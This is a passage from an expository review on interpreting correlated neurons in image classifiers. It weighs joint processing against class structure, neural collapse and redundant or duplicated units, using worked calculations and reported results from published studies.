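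A third use has nothing to do with quantum physics. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, treat each picture as a point whose coordinates are a layer's activations. They call classes entangled when pictures of different classes lie about as close together as pictures of the same class. To measure this, they imagine picking a neighbour for each picture, with nearer pictures more likely, and take

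loss = −average of log(probability that the neighbour has the same class)

A high loss means that the classes overlap. As a network trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap in its last block first fell in every layer and then rose in all but the final one. Frosst and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the earlier layers find features that several classes share. Rewarding overlap in the hidden layers raised average test accuracy on MNIST from 98.82 to 99.16 per cent.

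Overlap between classes and correlation between neurons can vary separately. Rotating the axes of the activation space preserves every distance between pictures, so the loss stays the same. But the rotation changes the correlations between the coordinates, and a suitable rotation makes them all zero. A layer whose classes are highly entangled by this measure may therefore have no correlated neurons.

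### Neurons that respond alike and neurons that matter alike

A more direct test of the working-group idea is to compare neurons that respond alike with neurons whose removal has similar effects. Meyes and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, did this for three copies of a small convolutional network, trained on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They recorded every unit's activation on the test pictures and used UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to place units with similar activations near each other. They then coloured this map in three ways:

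- by how active each unit was on an example picture of a class,
- by how selective it was, meaning how far its average activation for its best class exceeded its average for the others,
- by how much removing it changed the accuracy for one class compared with the others.

The first colouring supports the view, because units that were strongly active for one class clustered together, and different classes had different clusters. But the most selective units formed other clusters, and the units whose removal mattered most formed a third pattern. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to describe a unit's role. In the clothing network, removing certain units improved accuracy on one class.

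This is a problem for the claim that activity alone identifies working groups, but not a decisive one. Removing a single unit may do little harm if others in its group can compensate, and Meyes and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a unit that matters by itself from one that belongs to an important path. Their results for individual digits have the same ambiguity. Removing random units reduced accuracy most on 7 and least on 3, which could mean that the network uses more units for 7 or that it represents 3 more redundantly.

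The map also only partly reflects correlations, because it was made with UMAP's default settings, which compare the activations themselves. Two units with an r of 1 can lie far apart if one has ten times the activation of the other, and two nearly silent units lie close together whatever their r.

### Neuron communities and mixed labels

If correlated groups come from learning a task, they should be weaker or absent in a network with no real task to learn. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, tested this with fully connected networks on four image datasets, along with versions of two of them in which they had randomised the labels. They built a graph of each hidden layer as follows:

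1. For each class, list the 50 neurons with the highest average activation.
2. Link two neurons on the same list, with a weight equal to the share of that class's pictures on which both are above their own averages for the class.
3. Add up the links over all classes.

They then looked for communities, which are sets of neurons with more links to each other than to the rest of the graph. Modularity measures how far the links within communities exceed those expected in a random graph. As training went on, the lists of neurons overlapped less. In the first layer of the MNIST network, the number of neurons on exactly one digit's list rose from 110 to 156 between the first and last recordings.

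Mostafa and Mondal also report that modularity tends to rise with training accuracy. The last two columns below show the correlation between modularity and training accuracy across the recordings made during training, using their measure of modularity that allows for weights and overlap.

| Training data | Final training accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.56% | 0.36 | 0.77 |
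| MNIST, mixed labels | 12.44% | −0.63 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.80% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mixed labels | 11.02% | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The correlations are stronger with real labels in the second layer, as the working-group view predicts. But they don't disappear with mixed labels, and in the first layer one of them is strongly negative. The mixed-label networks also learned almost nothing, since guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy. Mostafa and Mondal therefore compared networks that learned with networks that mostly did not. A better control would be a network that had memorised the random labels, because it would have a task but no natural classes. The correlations also come from successive recordings of a single training run, so any quantity that rises steadily during training would correlate with accuracy.

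A more basic problem is that the graph links nearly every pair of neurons on a class's list, whether or not they are correlated. Two unrelated neurons that are each above average on half of a class's pictures will both be above average on a quarter of them, which gives their link a weight of 0.25. The graph therefore has one dense cluster per class because of how it is built, and its modularity depends largely on how little the lists overlap. The result is decent evidence that neurons become more specific to particular classes during training, but showing that they also form correlated groups would require subtracting the weight expected from unrelated neurons.

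### Functionally connected ensembles

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) tests for chance much more carefully and also examines what a group's joint activity does downstream. The network is a spiking version of ResNet-18, an image classifier with skip connections, trained on CIFAR-100. A spiking neuron outputs either a spike or nothing at each time step. Presenting 10,000 test pictures for four steps each gives a record of 40,000 entries per neuron.

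Each target neuron's group consists of the neurons in the previous layer whose correlation with it is positive and more than four standard deviations above chance. The researchers measured correlation with a coefficient for spikes instead of Pearson's r. This coefficient also runs from −1 to 1, and it depends little on how often each neuron fires. To estimate chance, they shifted the records along the sequence of pictures 150 times so that the records no longer lined up. The correlations were weak, but about 7 to 14 per cent of pairs passed the threshold, depending on the layers.

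The neurons in a group are all in the same layer, so their joint firing is relevant here, although the researchers selected them for their correlation with the target, not with each other. The target usually stayed inactive until a sizeable part of its group, about 16 per cent on average, fired together. Its probability of firing then rose steeply. Knowing which neurons in the group had fired added little to knowing how many had. We would expect this pattern from joint computation with a threshold.

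The evidence is still indirect. The neurons in each group were chosen because they tend to fire when the target does, so their combined firing is bound to predict the target's to some extent. The response curves were stable over four batches of pictures that the paper describes as held out, but the researchers had defined the groups on the full test set, which includes those batches. Sliding the records rules out chance as an explanation for the correlations, but not a common cause in the pictures, because it also breaks the records' alignment with the pictures.

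Many group members have no direct connection to the target. In the last pair of layers, connected and unconnected neurons contributed about equally. *Rare Events, Real Signals* attributes the unconnected neurons' contribution to correlations between features that the network learned in training, partly through indirect connections. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the response curve cannot simply describe how the target adds up its inputs.

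The most informative control shuffled the trained weights within each layer. In early and intermediate layers, the distribution of correlations and the share of significant pairs stayed largely the same. The steep response curves disappeared, and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups. Significant correlations between pairs therefore don't require the learned arrangement of weights, but the response to joint firing apparently does. This comparison still has a confound, because fewer than 40 per cent of the shuffled network's neurons stayed active, and in places fewer than 10 per cent. The paper leaves experiments that change the groups' activity to future work.

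### Correlation from a common task alone

All of these networks process real pictures, so their neurons share inputs as well as a task. Engel (1996), in *Correlation of internal representations in feed-forward neural networks*, separated these two factors mathematically. His calculation also covers a network that has fully learned random answers, a case the mixed-label networks did not cover.

The network has K hidden units, each with an output of 1 or −1. No two units share inputs, and a fixed rule combines the hidden outputs into an answer. The input patterns and correct answers are random. Engel considered weights that give the correct answer for every pattern when the number of patterns is close to the most the network can store. Without training, the hidden units would be uncorrelated, because their inputs are independent.

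After training, the correlation depends on the rule. The table shows the correlation (r) between two of the three hidden units, calculated from the probabilities that Engel derives for each combination of hidden outputs.

| Rule | r over all patterns | r when the answer is 1 | r when the answer is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the answer is 1 only if every unit gives 1 | 0.26 | undefined | −0.17 |
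| Majority: the answer is what most units give | −0.17 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Parity: the answer is the product of the units | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These values arise because learning leaves combinations that already give the correct answer unchanged and moves the others to the nearest one that gives it. Under the majority rule, if the correct answer is 1 but A and B give −1 and C gives 1, changing either A or B corrects the majority, so the other stays wrong. After training, all three units are right on one pattern in eight, and exactly one is wrong on each of the rest. When one unit is wrong the other two are right, which makes r negative among patterns with the same answer. Each unit is right more often than not, so the units' averages rise and fall together with the answer, which brings r closer to zero over all patterns.

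In *Correlations between hidden units in multilayer neural networks and replica symmetry breaking*, Malzahn and Engel (1999) describe such correlations as a measure of the division of labour between hidden units. They also relaxed a simplifying assumption of the original calculation, roughly that all sets of weights that solve the problem are equally similar to one another. For networks with three hidden units, this changed the correlations only slightly. *Storage capacity of correlated perceptrons* gives the same values for the majority rule as the original calculation, with an average product of −1/6 for two units (the −0.17 in the table).

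This result is the clearest support for the idea that a common task can make neurons correlate. It supports one kind of joint processing, joint computation, because the rule for combining the units determines their correlation. It does not support shared input, which the design excludes. It also does not show that correlated neurons represent related features, because random patterns contain nothing like an eye or a snout.

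The calculation also shows why one can't infer joint computation from r. Under the parity rule, reversing any single unit reverses the answer, so each unit's effect depends on all the others. Yet every pair has an r of 0, and no unit alone carries any information about the answer. Under the majority rule, units that cooperate have a negative r. Over all patterns, it equals −1/(2K) for a layer of K units, so it moves toward 0 as the layer grows. It is −0.02 for 25 units and −0.001 for 511, which would be too small to detect in most measurements.

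Only the AND rule gives a positive correlation, and it persists in wide layers, where r approaches 1/3. But this correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two answers. When the correct answer is 1, every unit gives 1, so there is no variation to correlate. When it is −1, r is slightly negative for three units and approaches zero as the number of units grows.

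## The case that classes and image statistics produce the correlations

Engel's network received random patterns, so its correlations could only come from the task. In photographs, by contrast, neighbouring pixels tend to be similarly bright, and pictures with the same label share parts and colours. This suggests a deflationary view, in which r mainly reflects how the pictures and labels are arranged. Two neurons correlate because the things they respond to occur in the same pictures, whether or not the network uses the combination. The view is most convincing for the first and last layers, because first-layer neurons inherit the correlations between pixels and training pulls last-layer activations towards one value per class.

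### How correlated inputs make correlated neurons

A few lines are enough to derive the formula, mentioned earlier, that links the covariance of two pre-activations to the weights and the inputs. Write neuron i's pre-activation as

a_i = w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + constant

The constant shifts the neuron's mean by the same amount as its values, so it drops out of the covariance. What remains is a sum over all pairs of inputs, one to neuron i and one to neuron j:

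cov(a_i, a_j) = sum over k and l of w_ik × w_jl × cov(x_k, x_l) = w_i′ S w_j

Here w_i and w_j are the two neurons' lists of incoming weights, ′ means the first list is written as a row, and S is the table of covariances between all inputs. The terms in which k and l are the same input come from shared input. The other terms come from correlations between different inputs, and they can be large even when the shared terms are zero.

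If neighbouring pixels correlate at 0.8, two neurons that read one pixel each also correlate at 0.8, as in the earlier case with X and Y, or at −0.8 if one weight is negative. The effect grows when neurons read more pixels. Suppose A and B each add up ten different pixels with a variance of 1, and all twenty pixels correlate with one another at only 0.3. The covariance of A and B is then 100 × 0.3 = 30 and the variance of each is 10 + 90 × 0.3 = 37, so they correlate at 30/37, or about 0.81.

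ReLU weakens these correlations more when they are negative. For normally distributed pre-activations with a mean of zero, it turns a correlation of 0.8 into 0.75 and a correlation of −0.8 into −0.43.

But r depends on the weights as well as the pictures, because the weights determine which input correlations carry over to the neurons. Suppose A subtracts one pixel from another, B does the same with two other pixels, and all four pixels correlate with each other at 0.8. The four terms of the covariance are then 0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and 0.8, so r is 0. Neurons that detect edges work roughly like this, discarding the brightness that all the pixels share. In later layers, S is the covariance of the previous layer's activations, which already depends on learned weights.

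### Common causes within a class

Pictures of a single class still vary, and one varying property can drive hundreds of neurons at once.

Brightness is the simplest image statistic that can produce a correlation. If two neurons have nothing in common except their response to brightness, their correlation r is the product of each neuron's correlation with brightness. When brightness accounts for half of each neuron's variance, r is 0.5 if both respond to it in the same direction and −0.5 if they respond in opposite directions.

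The size of the object matters because researchers usually average a channel over positions. Suppose a dog covers a share s of each picture and grass covers the rest. A channel that outputs 1 on fur and 0 elsewhere averages s, and one that does the same for grass averages 1 − s. Across such pictures, their r is −1 only because a larger dog leaves less room for grass. If all the dogs are brown, a channel for brown has an r of 1 with the channel for fur.

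Backgrounds also bring features together, as in the earlier example of dogs that run on grass and lie on carpets.

### Neural collapse

In the last layer before the output, the labels can account for nearly all of r. The shrinking of within-class variation late in training, described earlier, is one of four changes that Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse. The second is that the class means become equally far from their common centre and from each other, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from that centre, is −1/(C − 1). The third is that the weights leading to each class's output line up with that class's mean, and the fourth is that the network's decision amounts to choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

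Once the within-class variation is gone, a neuron has the same activation for every training picture in a class. Its activations for the C classes form its class profile, and the correlation r between two neurons over all training pictures equals the correlation between their profiles.

With two classes, any two neurons in the layer whose means differ between the classes would have an r of exactly 1 or −1 after the collapse. A clustering method would then split the neurons into two groups, according to which class they respond to more strongly. Both results would occur whatever features the neurons had responded to before the collapse.

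The typical size of r shrinks as the number of classes, C, grows. Subtracting the mean from a profile of C numbers leaves it C − 1 independent directions to vary in, and r is the cosine of the angle between two such profiles. The squared cosines between one profile and C − 1 perpendicular directions add up to 1. If profiles point in random directions, the average r² is therefore 1/(C − 1), and the typical size of r is 1/√(C − 1).

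| Classes | Typical size of r |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Other arrangements of the profiles cannot make the correlations much weaker in a wide layer. The eigenvalues of a layer's correlation matrix add up to the number of neurons, n, and after complete collapse at most C − 1 of them are nonzero. Their squares add up to the sum of all the r² in the matrix, which is smallest, at n²/(C − 1), when C − 1 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For 512 neurons and ten classes, the typical r between different neurons therefore cannot fall below about 0.33, however the network processes its features.

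Individual correlations can still differ greatly. Suppose each neuron is active for only one of ten classes, and each class has the same number of neurons. Pairs that share a class, about a tenth of the total, then have an r of 1, and the rest have an r of −0.11. The root-mean-square correlation is again 0.33.

Jin and colleagues' three MNIST networks had average correlations of about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.4. A fully collapsed layer with ten classes would give about 0.27 for random profiles and 0.2 for neurons that each favour one class. The first two networks are therefore close to what the number of classes alone would produce, and only the third is clearly above it. Average correlations from different datasets can't be meaningfully compared without accounting for the number of classes, since moving from ten classes to 1,000 could lower them tenfold with no change in how neurons cooperate.

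### How far collapse extends

The argument can apply beyond the last layer, because earlier layers can collapse too. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, measured every layer of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four image datasets. They counted a layer as collapsed if within-class variance made up less than about a fifth of its total variance. In networks whose last layer collapsed, they found that collapse began at an earlier layer and continued through every layer after it.

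A fifth is a loose threshold, but it limits what within-class variation can contribute to r. For two neurons that each have exactly 20 per cent of their variance within classes,

r = 0.8 × (r of the class means) + 0.2 × (within-class r)

where the within-class r pools the deviations from all the class means. Even a perfect within-class correlation can then move the total by only 0.2.

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found a similar progression in three network designs. Within-class variability fell through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening with depth. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, however, training did not significantly reduce within-class variability. Depth itself seems to promote this clustering by class. *On the Implicit Bias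 Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that once a network is deeper than a certain threshold, the nearest class mean identifies the class almost perfectly in all the top layers. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a related rule for a solvable model without ReLU, in which the number of hidden layers divided by their width controls how within-class variability falls from layer to layer.

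Theorists disagree about whether training should favour collapse in many layers at once. The standard simplified model treats the features entering the upper layers as free variables. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli showed in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) that deep collapse is no longer optimal in this model with more than two layers and more than two classes, because penalties on the weights favour solutions that use fewer dimensions. Garrod and Keating extended this result to the loss function that most classifiers use in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024). They argue that deep collapse is still common because the loss surface contains more solutions with deep collapse.

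A low-rank solution would strengthen the case that class structure produces the correlations. If the means of ten classes span four dimensions instead of nine, the lower bound on the typical r in a wide layer rises from 1/√9 (0.33) to 1/√4 (0.5).

This view is harder to defend for large datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a version of ImageNet with 600 training pictures per class, so an ImageNet network may still have plenty of within-class variation in its last layer. Collapse is not inevitable on small datasets either. Rangamani and colleagues found two convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing, in which the within-class variance stayed high until the last layer.

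Most of these measurements also use training pictures, whereas researchers often compute r on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test pictures. Other researchers have found that collapse carries over to new pictures, so the question is unsettled. Where it doesn't carry over, class means explain less of r on new pictures than on training pictures.

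### What remains inside a class

Even a collapsed layer may retain information about individual pictures. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, giving aeroplanes and dogs, for example, the same label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these coarse labels until its last layer had collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes.

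To measure how much of the finer structure had survived, they used a clustering method to divide each coarse class in two, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier reached more than 93 per cent accuracy on the original test labels, about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten. The finer structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. It also appeared in DenseNet but not in VGG, two other convolutional designs.

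This is a good reply to the claim that the labels determine everything. It also shows how a total r can mislead. Suppose two neurons have identical profiles over the five coarse classes, and 1 per cent of each neuron's variance lies within classes. If one neuron's activity rises for dogs and the other's for aeroplanes, so that their within-class r is −1, their total r is still 0.98.

The surviving structure gives less support to the joint-processing view, because it follows the appearance of the pictures. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of related classes. Bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed in the last layer, but they separated from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Similarity between pictures can therefore explain correlations that the labels leave unexplained.

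In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with six layers of 4,096 neurons and computed the absolute r between every pair of neurons separately for each class. They summarised each class by the strongest set of links that joins all the neurons without forming a loop, with the links sorted by strength. They then split the pictures of each class into random halves and compared the summaries.

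We can measure how repeatable a correlation pattern is by splitting the images of one digit into two halves and comparing their patterns. In the last hidden layer of the untrained MNIST networks, the halves differed by about 1 per cent as much as different digits did. Late in training, this figure was 72 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 3 to 63 per cent. The correlation pattern within a class became much less repeatable as the layer collapsed, so a within-class correlation from such a layer needs checking on a second set of images.

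The result doesn't rule out stable working pairs, because sorting the links discards the information about which neurons they join. Each network was also split only once. Many neurons were inactive for whole classes. In the last hidden layer, 24 to 56 per cent of the neurons, depending on the dataset, output zero on every training picture of an average class. Their r within that class is undefined, and Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set it to zero. The main pattern held on three of the four datasets without the most affected neurons, but on CIFAR-100 only 161 neurons remained. Inactive neurons also produce correlation over all pictures, since two neurons that output zero for the same classes tend to rise together on the others.

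### Dependencies among output units

Similar classes can also make the network's outputs predictable from one another. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories*, studied the 1,000 output units of ImageNet classifiers, each of which gives the score for one class. They looked for a few scores whose weighted sum could replace another class's score. In a ResNet-50, they found

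score for great egret ≈ 0.573 × ostrich + 0.363 × blue heron + 0.314 × spoonbill + 0.026 × white stork

Replacing the egret score with this sum left accuracy on pictures of egrets at 92 per cent. The replacement worked less well for jellyfish in a ResNet-18, where accuracy on pictures of jellyfish fell from 84 to 72 per cent. Overall accuracy fell only from 61.0 to 60.9 per cent, but one class in 1,000 can hardly affect that figure.

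Feng and colleagues attribute the dependencies between class scores to covariance. They predict one class's score from a weighted sum of the others, choosing weights that keep the average squared error small, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. A score can be replaced this way when the table of average products between scores is redundant, and two classes whose scores have a small average product rarely appear in each other's formulas. Feng and colleagues didn't subtract the means first, so a large average product may partly reflect high average scores instead of correlation.

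Their most telling result here involves two networks that never exchanged information. They predicted a ResNet-50's hamster score from the scores that a separately trained transformer gave to broccoli, corn and guinea pigs. Accuracy on hamster pictures fell only from 100 to 94 per cent. Neurons in different networks cannot process features together, so the dependency must come from what the networks have in common, chiefly the pictures and the labels. A defender of the joint-processing view could reply that the same data may have taught both networks to combine features in similar ways, but even then a dependency between two outputs would not show that those outputs interact.

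Feng and colleagues also tried removing one hand-picked dependency from each of four networks, by penalising the average product of the two scores. In the ResNet-50, the weight linking the two classes fell from 1.10 to almost zero, and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 76.37 to 76.66 per cent. The dependency was evidently not necessary for the network's accuracy, although other weights may have changed to compensate.

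These dependencies also show that the networks had not reached full collapse, in which classes are evenly spaced. With 1,000 evenly spaced classes, the correlation between any two scores would be about −0.001, and egrets would be no closer to herons than to lorries.

### Class structure as something the network computes

Defenders of the joint-processing view can accept nearly all of this and reply that the class structure is itself a product of processing. An untrained network receives the same pictures, but its last hidden layer does not sort them by class. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, the standard measure of within-class variation relative to between-class variation fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end. The network had to combine edges, textures and parts to produce that change, so calling the result "class statistics" does not explain the processing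 away.

An experiment by Rangamani and colleagues supports this reply. They replaced some of the layers in ten-layer networks with fixed weights that had the geometry of full collapse, and trained only the layers below. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not lower accuracy, but fixing any of layers 2 to 6 as well did. The layers before the collapse therefore computed something that the fixed geometry could not replace.

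The reply is persuasive about the layer as a whole, but it doesn't show which pairs of neurons work together. Consider two networks that separate dogs from cats with two neurons each. In the first, A and B both output 2 for dogs and 0 for cats, and the dog score is A + B − 2. In the second, A outputs 0 for dogs and 2 for cats, B does the opposite, and the dog score is B − A. Both networks give every dog a score of 2 and every cat a score of −2, but the correlation between A and B is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. As noted earlier, rotating the activation space changes the correlations, and it preserves every score if the output weights rotate too. ReLU allows fewer such rotations because activations cannot be negative, but it permits the one that turns the first network into the second.

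Joint computation in the strict sense is also unlikely in the last hidden layer, because each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The neurons interact only when the network compares the scores. In earlier layers, where a later ReLU makes joint computation possible, the class means usually account for less of r.

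## The case that correlated neurons are duplicates

A simpler explanation for a strong correlation is that both neurons respond to the same feature. One group that Li and colleagues found contained four neurons from a single network that all responded to green objects. If such neurons are copies, they share a representation but compute nothing together. If neurons A and B are identical, a later neuron that gives them weights of 3 and 1 receives 3A + B = 4A, which it could get from A alone with a weight of 4.

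Duplicates would not be surprising, because designers often give a layer more neurons than the task needs, and averaging several imperfect detectors of a feature gives a more reliable one. There is good evidence that wide layers are highly redundant, but most of it concerns groups of neurons, so it doesn't reliably show whether two particular correlated neurons are copies.

### Prunable and redundant units

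If spare neurons become copies, wider networks should contain more of them. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, trained networks at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size, and counted two kinds of unit:

- Prunable units are ones the network can lose without much change to its output. The researchers removed random sets of units and estimated what share could go before more than 20 per cent of the predicted labels changed.
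- Redundant units have activations that equal a weighted sum of other units' activations in the same layer. To count them, the researchers took the number of units and subtracted the number of principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much variation they capture) needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance.

They tested AlexNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and small fully connected networks on synthetic data. Doubling the width more than doubled the numbers of redundant and prunable units in nearly every case. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels.

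Redundancy also depended on the size of the random starting weights. In AlexNets that started with smaller weights (Glorot initialisation), correlations in the last convolutional layer rose only slightly with width, and much of the extra capacity went into prunable units. A wide layer with spare capacity therefore need not be full of correlated neurons. With larger starting weights (He initialisation), correlations rose much more and the networks developed more redundant units. But small networks with 10,000 inputs showed the opposite pattern, with the most redundancy at the smallest starting weights.

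The number of redundant units also grew in networks that had memorised random labels and in networks whose inputs were uncorrelated. Redundancy therefore does not require natural classes or correlated pixels, which limits how much classes and image statistics can explain.

The growth rates are weaker evidence than they seem, though. If a layer needs 50 components whatever its width, doubling the width from 128 to 256 increases the number of redundant units from 78 to 206, a factor of 2.6. So if the number of redundant units more than doubles when the width doubles, this shows only that the number of components grows more slowly than the width.

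Casper and colleagues argue that redundancy in an untrained network would exactly double, because random weights make the units uncorrelated. But the measurement holds the weights fixed, so their argument has the same gap as the proof by Zhang and colleagues. In an untrained ReLU layer with ten independent, normally distributed inputs and no bias terms, 65 components are enough to explain about 97 per cent of the variance, however wide the layer is. Beyond 65 units, every further unit is therefore redundant before training starts.

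### Redundancy spread through a layer

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random selection of neurons in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 neurons were enough to keep accuracy on the training pictures close to 100 per cent. On CIFAR-100, about 200 of 1,024 were enough. A weighted sum of the selected neurons could reconstruct each of the others almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were practically uncorrelated.

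Doimo and colleagues call such a selection a clone. Clones appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training pictures. Neural collapse may partly explain them, since nine neurons are generally enough to reconstruct a fully collapsed layer with ten classes.

A clone copies the information in the whole layer, not the activations of any one neuron. The same is true of what Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, call diffused redundancy, which they define as

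DR = 1 − smallest share of neurons that, picked at random, reaches a share δ of the full layer's performance

To measure performance, they selected random neurons from the last layer before the output in networks trained on ImageNet, then trained a new linear classifier on those neurons for another set of pictures. They averaged the results over five random selections of each size. The table gives DR for δ = 0.9.

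| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (a vision transformer) | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a random tenth of the layer, about 205 neurons, reached 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy. To reach 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy at telling 102 kinds of flower apart, the same network needed 80 per cent of the layer's neurons. A neuron that is spare for one task may therefore be needed for another. Narrower layers were also less redundant. A ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in this layer needed nearly all of them.

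As the earlier DeiT-Large example showed, neurons can be redundant in this way without high correlations between pairs. Suppose each of 2,048 neurons is a different random mixture of the same 100 uncorrelated signals. Hardly any pair then looks related, because the typical size of r between two neurons is 1/√100, or 0.1. But any 100 of the neurons are generally enough to work out all 100 signals, and from those every other neuron's exact activation, so about 95 per cent of the layer is spare.

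One of Nanda and colleagues' experiments fits this view. They trained more ResNet-50s with dropout or with the DeCov penalty on covariance, and diffused redundancy stayed almost the same. If the redundancy depended mainly on correlated pairs, the penalty should have reduced it. However, they do not report whether r itself fell, and a network can satisfy DeCov by shrinking its activations.

### Linear dependence and synchronised neurons

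Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a theoretical account of why redundancy makes a network hard to interpret. They call a network degenerate if many different settings of its weights implement the same function. One source of degeneracy is linear dependence, where some fixed numbers c₁, c₂ and so on, not all zero, satisfy

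c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + … = 0 on every training input

Suppose the activations A₁, A₂, … of the neurons in one layer satisfy c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + … = 0 on a set of inputs, where the c's are constants that aren't all zero. Adding any multiple of the c's to the weights that lead into a later neuron changes nothing on those inputs. If the next layer has 100 neurons, there are 100 independent ways to alter its weights without effect, one for each neuron. The simplest case is two identical neurons, A and B, since A − B = 0. If a later neuron's weights on them are 3 and 1, they could be changed to 4 and 0, or 104 and −100, with the same result, so you can learn little from the individual weights about which neuron matters.

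Another source is synchronised neurons, which are ReLU neurons that are on for exactly the same inputs. While both are on, ReLU passes their pre-activations through unchanged, so the network can mix the two neurons and undo the mixing in the next layer.

Synchronised neurons can have a high r without being copies. Suppose neurons A and B are both on for every picture of a dog and off for all others, and dogs make up a tenth of the pictures. A's activation tracks fur length and B's tracks ear size, and the two are unrelated among dogs. If each neuron has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 when it is on, r over all the pictures is 0.89. Anyone looking for duplicates would probably pick this pair, although the neurons carry different information on every picture that activates them.

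Bushnaq and colleagues expect linear dependence and synchronisation in real networks to be approximate rather than exact. They expect this partly because singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, predicts a bias towards degenerate solutions. Their account gives a reason to look for redundancy in trained networks, but does not measure how common redundant pairs are.

### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves out

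Two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 share 81 per cent of their variance (0.9²). If we predict one from the other with the best straight line, the typical error is 0.44 (√0.19) of the predicted neuron's standard deviation. Whether these errors matter depends on which pictures they occur on.

Suppose neurons A and B have equal activations on every picture except those in one of 1,000 equally common classes, and that A's activations are no different on that class than on the others. Their correlation can still be 0.99 when B exceeds A by 4.5 standard deviations on every picture in that class. B might then be the network's best detector of that class. Removing B as a duplicate could make the network fail on the whole class, but overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points if the other classes were unaffected.

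Something like this may happen in practice. Nanda and colleagues found that dropping neurons reduced accuracy mostly on a few classes. Dropping one of two correlated neurons could also make similar classes harder to tell apart, because both neurons can respond to dogs in general while the difference between their responses separates one breed from another.

Two neurons can also each correlate strongly with a third but less strongly with each other. If A has an r of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C can be as low as 0.62. So the 156 dimensions that correlated above 0.9 with a single dimension in Chouman and colleagues' face network were not necessarily near copies of one another.

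A network can even depend on a tiny difference between two neurons. Let z and y be two uncorrelated quantities with a variance of 1, and suppose that, while both neurons are on, A = z + 0.01y and B = z. On these inputs their correlation is 0.99995. A later neuron with weights of 100 on A and −100 on B receives 100A − 100B = y. B does not carry y and A alone barely reveals it, so the two neurons are synergistic even though they look like duplicates.

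Training can produce such pairs. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes paths along which the error falls very slowly while two neurons' incoming weights become equal and their outgoing weights diverge to plus and minus infinity. In the limit, the pair acts as a gated linear unit, which multiplies one weighted sum of the inputs by a gate that depends on another. The two neurons' correlation approaches 1, but together they compute something that neither could compute alone.

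Ablation can make a neuron look essential even when it is an exact copy of another. Casper and colleagues describe a network with two identical halves whose outgoing weights are large and nearly cancel. With weights of 51 and −49, for example, two neurons with activation A together contribute 2A. Removing the second neuron raises the contribution to 51A.

### Merging correlated neurons

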